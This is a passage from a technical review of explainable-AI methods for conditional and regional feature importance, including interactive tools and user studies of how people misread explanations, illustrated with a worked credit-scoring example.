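Herbinger and colleagues tested the algorithm on a formula that has one interaction when a feature X₃ is positive and a different one when X₃ is negative. They set the algorithm to allow interactions between two features and split only on more complicated ones. With 2,000 simulated cases, it split at X₃ = 0, where the formula changes. The result is reassuring, but it comes from a single formula with an abrupt change, which is the easiest kind to find.

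Herbinger and colleagues' main experiment uses hourly bicycle rentals, where nobody knows the true regions. The algorithm divided the hours mainly into working days and other days. Predicted rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, as one would expect. They then measured how much disagreement remained on test data as they allowed more regions. The figures below are for one of their three models, and the other two gave similar results.

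| Methods compared | 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE curves and partial dependence plots | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Permutation importance and the importance of each feature on its own | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| Conditional and ordinary permutation importance | 26% | 6% | 3% |

The last row covers a different source of disagreement, dependence between features. The algorithm looks for regions where the features are nearly independent, so that conditional and ordinary permutation importance give similar results.

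Still, the algorithm is designed to reduce disagreement, so these figures mostly show that it works as designed, not that the model has separate regimes. Suppose the effect of savings fell steadily from 40 points at the lowest income to zero at the highest, with incomes spread evenly between them. There would be no natural place to divide the applicants, yet splitting them into two equal income groups would leave 25% of the disagreement, four groups would leave about 6%, and eight would leave less than 2%. Those reductions are larger than the ones in the first row of the table. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best when effects change abruptly and that smooth changes may require many regions. A reader who sees "income below £30,000" should therefore check whether the effect changes abruptly at £30,000.

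### Regions that come from the data

Molnar and colleagues also use decision trees to form their conditional subgroups, but these trees predict the feature of interest from the other features and don't use the model's output. In 2023 they tested the subgroups on data with ten features, where the outcome was the sum of all the features plus the product of X₁ and X₂. They varied how X₁ depended on the other features. Since they had written the formulas, they could calculate the true conditional permutation importance of X₁ and compare it with the estimates.

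The table gives the average squared error of the estimates over 1,000 repetitions with 3,000 cases. Imputation replaces the feature with a random forest's prediction plus noise. Knockoffs are artificial copies of the features that preserve the relationships among them.

| How X₁ depends on the other features | Subgroups | Imputation | Knockoffs | Ordinary shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
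| Linearly on one feature | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 37.40 |
| Differently in three groups | 1.00 | 144.77 | 626.80 | 1,156.32 |
| Linearly on nine features | 900.68 | 140.98 | 810.78 | 1,548.37 |

Subgroups work extremely well when the data consists of a few groups. They work badly when X₁ depends on many features at once, because a tree would need a huge number of splits to approximate nine linear relationships. Molnar and colleagues recommend imputation in that case.

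These are good results for estimating conditional permutation importance, but the subgroups can still miss the condition, as they would in the credit example. In the first row, the effect of one unit of X₁ is 1 + X₂, which is 0 when X₂ is −1 and 2 when X₂ is 1. Splitting on X₂ does not improve the trees' predictions, because X₂ does not help predict X₁.

### Grouping cases by what matters for them

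*Regional Explanations* proposes R-LOCO, a method that looks for places where different features matter. It trains one model on all the features, then one more for each feature, with that feature left out. For every case, it records how much the error rises without each feature and uses these increases as the case's importance values. A clustering algorithm groups cases with similar importance values, and R-LOCO reports the average importance in each cluster. It assigns a new case to the cluster whose members have the most similar feature values.

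In the credit example, the best guess for a low-income applicant without knowing their savings is 50, which is always 20 points off, so leaving out savings costs 20² = 400. The full lists are:

| Income | Savings | Cost of leaving out income | Cost of leaving out savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 4 | 0 |
| High | Low | 100 | 0 |
| Low | High | 64 | 400 |
| Low | Low | 1,600 | 400 |

The savings column shows the income condition perfectly, but clustering uses both columns, and the 1,600 dominates. If an analyst runs k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, with two clusters, it puts low-income non-savers in one and groups low-income savers with high-income applicants in the other, where savings appear to be worth about 44. With three clusters, low-income savers, low-income non-savers and high-income applicants each get their own cluster, and the importance of savings is correct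 in all three. Using too many clusters is therefore safer than using too few, which fits the simulations in *Regional Explanations*, where extra clusters did little harm.

The simulations compare R-LOCO with SHAP and LIME. LIME, another popular local method, creates artificial cases near the one it is explaining and fits a linear model to the black box's outputs for them. The simplest simulation has six independent features between −1 and 1. The output is X₁ + X₂ when X₆ is zero or negative and X₃ + X₄ when X₆ is positive. The simulation tests whether a method ranks the two features that matter for a case above the others, leaving X₆ out of the ranking. Two harder simulations use curved effects and products of features. The table shows the share of correct features each method found over 50 runs.

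| Method | Linear effects | Curved effects | Products, four regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO, clustering by feature values | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| One global ranking for all cases | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

The features are independent and the method can query the exact formula, so correlations and estimation errors cannot explain why SHAP gives credit to the wrong features. The reason is the same as for the +2 points that savings got for a high-income saver. When X₆ is negative, the output does not depend on X₃. But in half the orders, SHAP reveals X₃ before X₆, when there is still a 50% chance that X₆ is positive. X₃'s attribution is therefore a quarter of its value, while the attribution of X₁, which does matter, is three quarters of its own value. If X₃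 is more than three times as large as X₁, SHAP ranks the irrelevant feature higher.

This is a flaw, but the 41% is hard to believe. With attributions of three quarters for the relevant features and one quarter for the irrelevant ones, ranking by size should find about 80% of the correct features. Picking two of the five at random would find 40%. Something in the implementation or scoring probably makes SHAP look much worse than it is. The best result for SHAP and LIME also differs between the text and the table, with 66% in one and 53% in the other.

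*Regional Explanations* also overstates the flaw when it claims that SHAP gives importance to features that do not influence the model's output. When features are independent, SHAP gives exactly zero importance to a feature that the model never uses. The problem arises only for features that the model uses for other inputs, like X₃. This is still the important problem for someone who wants to know when a feature matters.

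R-LOCO's results depend mostly on the clusters. When given the true regions, it is almost perfect, but in the hardest simulation it finds 67% of the correct features, barely more than clustering by feature values does. It can also fail completely when a feature matters equally in two regions but in opposite directions. If savings added 20 points for one group and subtracted 20 for another, leaving savings out would produce errors of the same size in both, so clustering could not separate the groups. *Regional Explanations* describes a case like this and suggests recording the direction of the error as well as its size.

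R-LOCO retrains the model without each feature, so its results partly reflect the data. The duplicate bank statement would reduce the importance of savings to zero here too, because a model retrained without the savings entry would use the statement instead.

### Counting what changes in counterfactuals

*FLEX* (Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark, 2025) builds regional importance from counterfactual explanations. It generates several counterfactuals for each case and counts how often each feature changes. If savings change in six out of ten counterfactuals for an applicant, savings get a score of 0.6. A feature's score for a region is its average over the cases there. For numerical features, the analyst can count only changes above a certain size.

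FLEX relies on the analyst to choose a condition, such as drivers with over ten years of experience, rather than searching for regions itself. It then takes a random case that meets the condition and its four nearest neighbours that also meet it. Each case has ten counterfactuals, so the results for a region are based on 50 counterfactuals from five similar cases.

Keshtmand and colleagues applied this to a random forest that predicts the severity of traffic accidents in Addis Ababa. Across 200 severe accidents, driving experience changed most often (0.34), just ahead of the cause of the accident (0.33). These scores had a correlation of 0.35 with the scores in the region of experienced drivers and 0.50 with those in the region of inexperienced drivers. The researchers conclude that explanations based on global patterns may not apply to every subgroup.

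That may well be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Each correlation is based on only nine features, so it is very imprecise. The experiment also lacks a second group of five experienced drivers, which might have differed from the first as much as the inexperienced drivers did. The description of the experienced drivers is inconsistent, since it gives the type of junction as the biggest contributor to severity in one place and the movement of the vehicle in another. Unlike the simulations above, the experiment has no known answer to check the results against.

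In 42% of cases, the counterfactuals also reduced the driver's experience from "more than ten years", which made the model predict a less severe accident. Keshtmand and colleagues find this surprising and suggest that experienced drivers may be overconfident. They propose retesting drivers some years after they get their licence, but say that experts should look at the results first. However, the counterfactuals only show what changes the random forest's prediction, not what makes accidents less severe.

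In the credit model, FLEX also could not show that savings matter only at low incomes, because it would never analyze a high-income applicant. It starts from cases with an undesirable outcome, and the lender refuses only applicants with low income and low savings. Counterfactuals for these applicants would change savings, income or both, so savings would still get a substantial score.

### What can go wrong with the regions

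Even a good search can return different regions when an analyst repeats it on new data. If two candidate splits are almost equally good, a few unusual cases can decide which one the search chooses, and every later split depends on that choice. Herbinger and colleagues repeated their bicycle experiment with five random seeds and found that the remaining disagreement was usually similar. This is encouraging, but two quite different trees can leave the same amount of disagreement. An analyst who wants to report "savings matter below £30,000" should rerun the search on several random samples and count how often it splits on income, and at what threshold.

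Having many candidate splits makes this worse. With 50 features and 40 cut points each, the first split has up to 2,000 candidates, and some are likely to look useful by chance. To guard against this, Molnar and colleagues recommend finding the regions on one part of the data and measuring importance on another. A bad split can still occur, but the difference in importance between its two regions will usually shrink or disappear on the new data.

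Importance estimates from small regions are unreliable. Molnar and colleagues show that if a feature is independent of the others, the variance of its estimated importance is inversely proportional to the number of cases in the region. An estimate from a region with 5% of the data therefore has 20 times the variance of one from all the data, and its typical error is about four and a half times as large. Their finding that temperature has no importance on humid summer days comes from one of four groups in a test set of about 219 days. It could easily be right, but it needs more data. Larger regions give more reliable estimates but may mix cases that the model treats differently.

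Correlated features cause a subtler problem, because several descriptions can fit the same region. In the bicycle data, Molnar and colleagues divide the days by season to explain the effect of temperature, and by temperature to explain the effect of season, but summer days and warm days are largely the same. If the lender's data had a column for job type that always matched income, "savings matter for low-income applicants" and "savings matter for manual workers" would describe exactly the same people, and the algorithm would have to pick one description arbitrarily.

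Both descriptions would predict real applicants' scores equally well, but they would lead to different beliefs about the model, and a reader could reasonably object to only one of them. To find out which column the model uses, the analyst would have to change one column without changing the other, which means querying the model about applicants who do not exist.

Finally, a correct region may be useless to the reader. R-LOCO's clusters are lists of cases, and no one can learn a condition from a list of 300 applicants. *Regional Explanations* deals with this by training a decision tree to predict the clusters. In the simplest simulation, the tree split first on X₆, the correct variable. Methods that use trees to find the regions provide conditions in words from the start, but the number of regions can double with every level of the tree. Molnar and colleagues limited their plots to four subgroups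 because they considered eight curves in one plot impractical.

That limit is a sensible guess about readers, but testing it requires experiments with people. The simulations only show whether an algorithm recovered a formula that its designers already knew. Nobody had to read the regions, state the condition in their own words or predict a new case. Most people could still misunderstand the explanations from an algorithm with a perfect score, or learn the main point from one that got a few boundaries wrong.

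### Language models

The methods above work on tables, where every case has the same columns. A language model's features are tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up a text. The fifth token might be "loan" in one prompt and "the" in another, so dividing prompts by their fifth token would be pointless. An analyst can instead look for interactions within a single text by removing sets of tokens and recording how the output changes.

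A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples that could interact, too many to test one by one. A practical method has to assume that only a few of these interactions matter. It can then remove many random sets of tokens and look for a short list of interactions that accounts for the resulting outputs. If the output instead depends a little on thousands of combinations, the short list will leave out most of what the model does.

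An interaction within one text is also a local finding. "Not" and "good" may interact in one film review but not in another where they are three paragraphs apart. To generalize from one text to a region, the analyst needs features that many texts share, such as whether a review contains a negation. Herbinger and colleagues suggest a similar step for image models, applying their method to concepts. Somebody then has to choose the concepts, and the search can only find conditions that those concepts express.

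A user can also ask a language model which parts of the prompt affected its answer. The reply has a big advantage over attribution scores because it can include an explicit condition, such as "the savings mattered because the income was low". But the reply is generated text, so it can be plausible without being true. The user can test it as with the credit model, by submitting all four combinations of income and savings and comparing the answers. Since a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, the user should repeat each query several times before believing the result.

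## Interactive tools and what their design studies show

Real models have too many combinations of features for anyone to try them all, so users need help deciding what to look at. Interactive tools offer different amounts of help. Some only let users edit a case and see the new output, while others search for conditions and let users inspect the results. (Interactivity here means that users can change inputs, conditions or settings and see what happens. It has nothing to do with feature interactions.)

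### Editing one case

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) introduced an open-source application for probing a model with very little code. *Towards Responsible AI* (2022) describes its three screens, which are for editing cases, measuring performance and fairness, and viewing statistics about the features. On the editing screen, each case is a coloured point. A loan officer can select an applicant, change the applicant's savings and see the new output. The officer can also compare the applicant with a counterfactual, which in this tool is a similar case with a different outcome. The officer decides which applicant to start from and what to change.

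Gamut gives users more to look at. Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, built it for generalized additive models, which predict by adding up one curve per feature:

prediction = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

The screen has three linked parts. The first shows the curves, with the selected case as an amber dot on each. The second is a chart that breaks the case's prediction into steps, one per feature. The third is a table of the data. When users move the mouse along a curve, they see what the prediction would be at other values of that feature. When they move it over another row in the table, a second chart of steps appears for comparison. In a model of house prices, for example, two houses have similar predicted prices, $190,606 and $188,620. The charts show that a quality rating of 8 adds $22,295 to the first prediction, while a rating of 6 subtracts $14,340 from the second,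 so other features must offset most of that gap.

Gamut is easy to read because each curve applies to every house. A quality rating of 9 adds about $50,000 whatever the size or age of the house, so users who edit one house and generalize to the others will be right. Generalizing from one case would mislead them about the credit model. Gamut displays additive models, which cannot contain feature interactions, so nobody could use it to discover that savings matter only when income is low.

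Hohman and colleagues suggest using additive models to explain more complex ones, but this could mislead applicants. The additive model that best approximates the lender's gives high-income applicants a score of 84 with savings and 76 without, and low-income applicants 54 with savings and 46 without. A low-income applicant without savings would conclude from it that saving more would raise their score to only 54, below the 60 needed for a loan, when they would actually score 70 and get the loan.

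### Choosing the features or the region

*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) averages a model's predictions for real cases, without using edited ones. The user picks a case and a feature for the horizontal axis, and a grey curve shows the average prediction at each value of that feature. When the user adds a second feature, FINCH keeps only cases that resemble the selected one on that feature and draws a new purple curve for them. Each further feature narrows the group again. The previous curve stays visible in a paler purple, and shading marks what has changed.

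For hourly bicycle rentals, the grey curve has peaks at rush hour. Adding the weekend replaces them with a single afternoon peak, and adding winter lowers the whole curve. To help users decide what to add next, FINCH shows a small chart for each remaining feature and ranks the charts by interaction strength.

In the credit example, the grey line for savings rises from 70 to 78. If the selected applicant has a low income, adding income produces a purple line that rises from 30 to 70. If the applicant has a high income, the purple line is flat at 80. This flat line is more informative than in the What-If Tool because the grey line stays on the screen. If savings raise the average score by 8 points but do nothing for people with high incomes, they must raise it by more than 8 points for some other applicants. The user still has to infer this from the two lines.

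An optional view separates the new feature's own effect from its interaction with the earlier features. Low income by itself lowers the average score by 24 points, so FINCH would draw a dotted line 24 points below the grey one, running from 46 to 54. The interaction is the gap between this line and the purple one, which is −16 points without savings and +16 with them.

A group can include cases that don't match its condition, because FINCH always includes at least the 50 most similar cases. Suppose the data covered only 150 applicants, 30 of them with low income. FINCH would add 20 high-income applicants to the low-income group, and savings would seem to add 24 points instead of 40. FINCH shows the make-up of each group next to the curve, so an attentive user could notice this. FINCH also cannot separate the effects of features that always go together, because it never edits a case. For example,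 a bank statement that always matched the savings entry would have the same curve, even if the model ignored it.

People can also easily compare the wrong groups. Kleinau and colleagues use FINCH on a model of diabetes risk and report that high blood pressure neutralizes the protective effect of exercise. The curves they describe cover everybody, then people who exercise, then people who exercise and have high blood pressure. The claim may be right, but checking it also requires a curve for people with high blood pressure who do not exercise. In the credit example, the average score is 74 for everybody, 78 for savers and 70 for savers with low income. Someone who read these numbers the same way would conclude that low income cancels the benefit of savings, but in that example only low-income applicants benefit from savings.

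MUSE, short for Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations, produces rules instead of curves. According to *How do I fool you?* (2019), it imitates a black box with if-then statements nested two deep, and looks for a set that is easy to read and agrees with the model. The outer statements define regions, and the inner ones give the model's decision within each region. For the lender, the result could be:

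- If income is low, approve applicants with high savings and refuse those with low savings.
- If income is high, approve.

Users can name the features that should define the regions. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017), an earlier paper on a similar method, explains that this helps when a general explanation leaves out a feature the user cares about, such as age for someone who wants to know how a model treats patients over 50. In the credit example, where two descriptions are equally correct, an officer could get the other one by asking for regions based on savings instead.

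But rules can match a model's decisions without mentioning the features it uses. *How do I fool you?* adapts MUSE to produce rules that agree closely with a black box but leave out features people would object to. With the lender's data, someone could hide the role of savings by writing all the rules in terms of the matching bank statement.

In *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025), an algorithm proposes the regions and the user revises them. Divisi runs inside a computational notebook, a document that mixes code and results. It lists groups of cases that stand out, each defined by a rule, and users can re-rank the list by properties such as error rate or group size. A map shows how the groups overlap. Users can also edit a rule and see how the group's results change. For the lender, the list might start with applicants who have low income and low savings, whose average score is 30. Removing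 the savings condition raises the average to 50, and removing the income condition instead raises it to 70, close to the overall 74. This suggests that low savings reduce the score mainly when income is also low. The 13 data scientists who tried Divisi similarly used the editor to see how much each part of a rule contributed.

### Letting the tool group the cases

*VINE* (Britton, 2019) starts from ICE curves and, for each feature, groups curves with similar slopes. It then looks for the single yes-or-no question about the other features, such as "is income low?", that best separates each group from the remaining cases. It merges groups that get nearly the same description.

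The opening screen has a small chart for each feature. Charts of important features are near the top, and charts of features with strong interactions are towards the right. In Britton's bicycle model, the chart for working days is at the bottom right because this feature usually matters little but has a large effect under one condition. The chart for savings would probably be in a similar place, and an officer who knew how to read the screen would have a good reason to click on it.

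Clicking a chart enlarges it. A black line shows the ordinary partial dependence curve and a coloured line shows each group, with thicker lines for larger groups. Each group's description appears beside the chart, with the group's size and how accurately the description identifies its members. Clicking a coloured line reveals the individual curves behind it. For features with only two values, VINE draws bars instead of lines, so the chart for savings would have a black bar of 8 points, a bar of 40 points labelled with low income, and no visible effect for high income. Of the tools here, VINE comes closest to giving users the condition without their having to ask for it.

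One question per group is not enough for a condition that depends on two features together. The user could tell from the accuracy figure that the description was poor, but would have to find a better one.

Britton tested VINE with a program that simulates a reader by taking one value from each chart, adding them up and comparing the total with the model's prediction. The totals from VINE's charts were closer to the model's predictions than those from ordinary partial dependence plots. Britton admits that people are unlikely to do this exact calculation. The test measures how much information the charts contain, but a person might take away much less.

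### Putting constraints on the answer

*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) lets users describe the answer they are looking for by writing conditions as linear equations and inequalities in Python. It works on decision trees, which can be the model itself or an imitation of a black box. It returns every solution as a set of conditions in the same form, which users can include in their next query.

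A small example in the paper is a decision tree for the state of a cup of water. The water is liquid if the room temperature plus the warming from a heater is between 0 and 100 degrees. Most explanation methods would need both numbers. With ReasonX, the user can give only a room temperature of −10 and learn that the water is liquid if the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees.

A loan officer could ask the tool for two applicants with the same income but different savings, one approved and one refused, without specifying the income. In the only solution, both applicants have low incomes. If the officer then adds the condition that income is high, there is no solution. The officer can therefore use the tool to find out directly when savings matter, but has to know how to write the question as constraints.

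The answer depends on how well the tree imitates the lender's model. State and colleagues say that the tree needs to match the black box closely, but high overall agreement can hide the exception that the user is looking for. The lender refuses only 10% of applicants, so a tree that approved everyone would agree with the lender's model 90% of the time and contain no savings condition. ReasonX also explains classes such as "approved" and "refused", so it would not show a change from 80 to 61 points. State and colleagues evaluated it with worked examples and numerical comparisons with other tools.

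### From a global ranking to the income condition

Suppose an officer knows nothing about the lender's model and starts with a global ranking. Income has a permutation importance of 9.6 points, and savings has one of 4. The officer might reasonably conclude that both matter to everyone and that income matters more.

Feature rankings can hint that one feature's importance depends on another. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (Schuler, 2025) describes SAInT, a tool that shows two bars per feature. One is the share of the variation in scores that the feature explains alone, and the other includes its interactions. Across the lender's applicants, savings explain 7% alone but 36% with interactions, while income explains 64% alone and 93% with interactions. The gaps show that the two features interact, but not whether savings matter at low incomes or at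 high ones.

The officer opens a case. The applicant probably has high income, since 80% of applicants do. The most natural way to explore is to change one feature, look at the score, change the feature back and try the next one. The table shows the results for each possible starting point. The last two columns describe the applicant the officer never sees, because that would require changing both features at once.

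| Starting applicant | Score | Change if savings switch | Change if income switches | Expected score if both switch | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, high savings | 80 | 0 | −10 | 70 | 30 |
| High income, low savings | 80 | 0 | −50 | 30 | 70 |
| Low income, high savings | 70 | −40 | +10 | 40 | 80 |
| Low income, low savings | 30 | +40 | +50 | 120 | 80 |

If the officer starts with a high-income saver, removing the savings doesn't change the score and lowering the income reduces it by 10 points, so the officer would expect an applicant with neither to score 70. That applicant actually scores 30. If the officer starts with a low-income applicant instead, they learn that savings add 40 points but have no reason to think that this depends on income. They would then expect a high-income applicant without savings to score 40, when the real score is 80. The officer could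 change each feature in turn, read every result correctly and still be wrong about the combination they didn't try.

The officer must leave income at low while editing savings to find the condition. This edit now lowers the score from 70 to 30. The What-If Tool's counterfactual could prompt this discovery. Everyone the lender refuses has low income and low savings, so the refused case shown beside a high-income saver would differ in both features and score far below 70.

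A careful officer would then repeat the comparison for a few other applicants in case a third feature is involved. With VINE or MUSE, the officer could skip most of this work if the tool's description included income. We would have to study real officers to learn whether they would explore this way or stop after the first flat result.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to find out how often researchers ask such questions. With a librarian, they searched titles and abstracts in the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, leaving out reviews. They then searched these for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback", which left 253 to read. Sixteen were off topic, 109 contained no test on people and 128 did. Those 128 are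 0.7% of the total. (A news page from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work, gives the number as 126.)

The true share is almost certainly higher, because Suh and colleagues read only papers whose title or abstract contained one of their search phrases, and "user study" was not among them. The papers on Gamut, FINCH and DashAI (described below) all report studies with people, but their abstracts contain none of the phrases. Suh and colleagues respond that even if their estimate were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five papers evaluated explanations with users. On either estimate, most researchers who propose an explanation method do not test it on people.

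Suh and colleagues included a paper among the 128 if it reported any experiment with people, whatever the result. Thirteen of the papers do not report how many people took part, and some involved only two or three experts. In many, participants mainly had to say whether they found the method explainable or preferred it to an obviously bad alternative. Such ratings do not show whether participants inferred a model's logic correctly. In *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020), for example, participants scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on criteria including how easily they could infer a model's logic, and MUSE came last of three methods on text.

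### Three studies with users

The studies of Gamut, FINCH and DashAI are more informative, because the researchers watched people work. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added partial dependence plots, permutation importance and a version of SHAP to DashAI, a program for training models without writing code.

| | Gamut | FINCH | DashAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 professional data scientists | 5 machine-learning experts | 10 novices and 10 experts |
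| Training | Tutorial on diamond prices | Guided tasks on bicycle rentals | Demonstration video |
| Tasks | About ten questions on each of two models | Questions about a diabetes model | Produce explanations and interpret them aloud |
| Task results | Everyone answered the questions | No score reported | 80–100% success per task |
| Usability | Averages of 6.0 to 6.67 out of 7 | 82 out of 100 | No score reported |

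FINCH scored 82 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire about how easy a system is to use. Kleinau and colleagues describe this score as excellent. Abarca and colleagues gave their participants the same questionnaire but do not report the score.

Gamut's participants moved constantly between the curves and individual predictions. Those new to machine learning preferred explanations of single cases, more experienced ones used the curves more, and the most experienced combined the two. One participant noticed that looking only at the top features would be misleading, because many small contributions can add up to a large part of a prediction. Others at first thought the chart for one house described the whole model. Hohman and colleagues also saw participants justify an explanation without asking whether it was correct. A participant with a doctorate in statistics worried about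 correlated features and suggested adding interaction terms. This was the right concern because Gamut is limited to additive models.

FINCH was the only one of the three tools built to show interactions. The five experts all quickly understood what happened when they restricted the data by one feature, but some needed help when they added more features. All five struggled with the view that separates a feature's own effect from its interactions, and only three eventually felt they understood it. The experts were professors, researchers and others with a lot of experience in machine learning, so a loan officer would probably find this view even harder.

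In the DashAI study, half the participants worked through the three kinds of explanation one by one and the other half looked at them together. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups. Novices tended to be more satisfied than experts, who more often found the explanations incomplete or short on detail, but with 20 people this difference could be chance (p = 0.082). Success was lowest on the SHAP task, at 80%, which is eight out of ten people if only the step-by-step group did this task, as the paper's appendix indicates.

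### What task success leaves open

Participants in the DashAI study had just watched a video on how to interpret each kind of explanation. They succeeded if the explanation appeared on the screen and they interpreted it aloud. This is a sensible test of whether people can operate the program, but someone could pass it with the credit model without learning that savings matter only at low incomes. They could correctly explain that savings have an importance of 4 points, raise the average score from 70 to 78, and contributed +12 to a particular applicant's score.

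Answering questions with the tool open has a similar problem, because Gamut's participants could read many answers from a curve. Those answers show that they had learned to read the curve. To find out what participants had learned about the model, Hohman and colleagues would have had to close the tool and ask for predictions on new cases. Some answers may also have come from what participants already knew. Most people expect a better-built house to cost more, and Hohman and colleagues noticed participants using the model to confirm what they already believed. Comparing them with a group that answered the same questions without Gamut would have shown how much the tool added.

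High ratings are also inconclusive. Participants in the DashAI study were asked whether the explanations showed them how accurate the model was, and the median answer was "strongly agree". None of the three methods measures this; permutation importance shows only a loss of accuracy, not the model's original accuracy. Participants may have been thinking of the model's results, which they had seen in an earlier task, but in that case they were not rating the explanations. Kleinau and colleagues cite research in which even an explanation without meaningful content increased people's trust.

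Abarca and colleagues conclude that explanations improved participants' confidence and their sense that they could predict the model. But the study had no group without explanations and no ratings from before participants saw them, so it cannot show an improvement. The trust questionnaire was also not very reliable, as Abarca and colleagues acknowledge.

### What a quiz would miss

Design studies shouldn't be treated as tests of learning, but they are still worth doing because they can reveal questions that someone writing a quiz would not think to include. Before building Gamut, Hohman and colleagues asked nine machine-learning researchers and practitioners what people should be able to ask a model. Their answers included how several cases compare, which cases are similar and where predictions are uncertain, as well as which features matter.

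Some users also had goals other than understanding the model. Many of Gamut's participants used models to learn about their data, and nearly all described having to explain results to colleagues who would decide whether to use a model. One said she would show the tool to lawyers. A quiz on the model's behaviour would have measured how well these participants understood the model without revealing what they were trying to do.

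The participants' requests are particularly useful for designing tools that reveal conditions. Gamut's participants wanted to compare whole groups of cases, as an officer would need to do to see that savings matter in one income group and not in another. A FINCH user asked for a written description of the current group. Before building Divisi, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed experts, one of whom had relied on published research to choose which of thousands of medical diagnosis codes to examine. That expert would have looked only where someone had already found a disparity. In a later test of Divisi, the data scientists especially valued discovering variables they had not expected to matter.

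Observing users can also explain their wrong answers. One FINCH user thought the band around a curve showed the model's uncertainty about its prediction, when it showed how much predictions varied among the cases behind the curve. A quiz would have recorded the mistake, but Kleinau and colleagues could also see that the word "uncertainty" had caused it, because participants were thinking aloud.

Small studies are also better at finding failures than at confirming successes. If only 80% of data scientists could answer all the questions about Gamut, there would be a 7% chance that all twelve participants did. But if 80% of experts could easily understand FINCH's interaction view, the chance that all five participants would struggle with it would be about 1 in 3,000. Five people were therefore enough to show that the view needed more work. Kleinau and colleagues say it may need a major redesign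 or a longer tutorial.

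## How people read feature importance when they are observed

People who draw a wrong conclusion from an explanation have often read the chart correctly, but used it to answer a question that the explanation doesn't contain enough information to answer. Such a conclusion is called an out-of-scope inference. A quiz can record a wrong answer but not the reasoning behind it, so several groups of researchers have watched people read explanations and asked them to justify their conclusions.

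### Four questions about one applicant

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. A neural network with 73% accuracy used six features to score applications for a higher card limit. Participants saw three local explanations for one applicant, Alex, who had scored 31: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual explanation and a set of ICE curves. They had two minutes with each one, then answered four questions using only that explanation and said how they had reached each answer.

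None of the explanations contained the answers to all four questions. In the table, "yes" marks a question whose answer the explanation contains. The numbers show how many of the nine participants inferred an answer that the explanation does not contain.

| Question | SHAP | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact on the score? | yes | 7 | 9 |
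| Did this feature help or hurt Alex? | yes | 4 | 6 |
| Would a higher value of this feature raise the score? | 4 | 1 | yes |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 | yes | yes |

Participants generally answered the "yes" questions correctly. Xuan and colleagues write that participants rarely concluded that the information was missing on the other questions. However, the numbers in the table add up to 34 out of a possible 63, and the paper does not explain what participants did in the other 29 cases.

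Four participants used SHAP scores to decide which way to change a feature. One said three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". In the lender's model, this rule works for a low-income applicant without savings, whose attribution for savings is −12 and who would gain 40 points by saving. A high-income applicant without savings also has a negative attribution, −2, but would gain nothing. The rule would be worse for a feature like debt, where a negative attribution may well mean the value is too high.

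Seven participants assumed that the features in the counterfactual explanation were the most important ones. Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant with low income and low savings that high savings would have been enough for approval. Someone making this assumption would conclude that low savings were the main cause of the applicant's score of 30. But the score is 44 points below average, and SHAP attributes 32 of those points to income.

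Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", by analogy with leaky abstractions in software. An explanation simplifies a model by hiding details, including how the explanation method works. Readers can find the longest bar in a chart without those details, but they need them to work out what else the chart implies. The participants filled in the missing details with plausible guesses, apparently without noticing that they were guessing.

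The questions may have encouraged this. When an interviewer asks "which three features had the biggest impact?", people will reasonably assume there is an answer. In a later online experiment with 316 people, Xuan and colleagues offered "cannot tell from this explanation" as an option.

The interviews show how the errors arise, but nine people are too few to show how common the errors are. Even if the participants were a random sample, four out of nine would be compatible with a population rate anywhere from about 14% to 79%. They were not a random sample, since they had responded to flyers on social media.

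### One applicant's curves and everybody else

All nine participants ranked the features by the shape or steepness of their ICE curves, which can give a different ranking from SHAP. For the lender's low-income applicant with savings, the savings curve spans 40 points and the income curve only 10, but income has the larger SHAP score in magnitude (−16, against +12 for savings). A reader who ranks savings first is not obviously wrong, because "impact on the score" could reasonably mean how far the score would move if the feature changed. It is clearly a mistake, though, to assume that the two rankings measure the same thing.

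All nine also made the more serious error of assuming that Alex's trends held for other applicants. An ICE curve holds the other features at one person's values, so Alex's curve shows only what happens for someone who is otherwise like Alex. It applies to everybody only if the feature does not interact with any other. Participants who generalized from Alex were therefore assuming, probably without realizing it, that importance is not conditional.

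In the lender's model, a reader who sees only a low-income applicant's savings curve will expect savings to help everyone, which is wrong for four in five applicants. If the reader sees only a high-income applicant's flat line, they will expect savings to help no one, which is wrong for every applicant the lender refuses.

Goldstein and colleagues proposed ICE plots to show such differences by drawing many people's curves on the same chart. Participants saw only Alex's curves, so nothing on the screen would have made them doubt that the curves were typical. Xuan and colleagues also asked participants to predict a second applicant's score using only Alex's explanations. The task partly invites the error, because anyone who has to make a prediction will use whatever information is available. Better evidence comes from the reason participants gave, that the model would respond to the features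 in the same way for every applicant. They had no grounds for this belief, although it could be roughly true of a model with few interactions.

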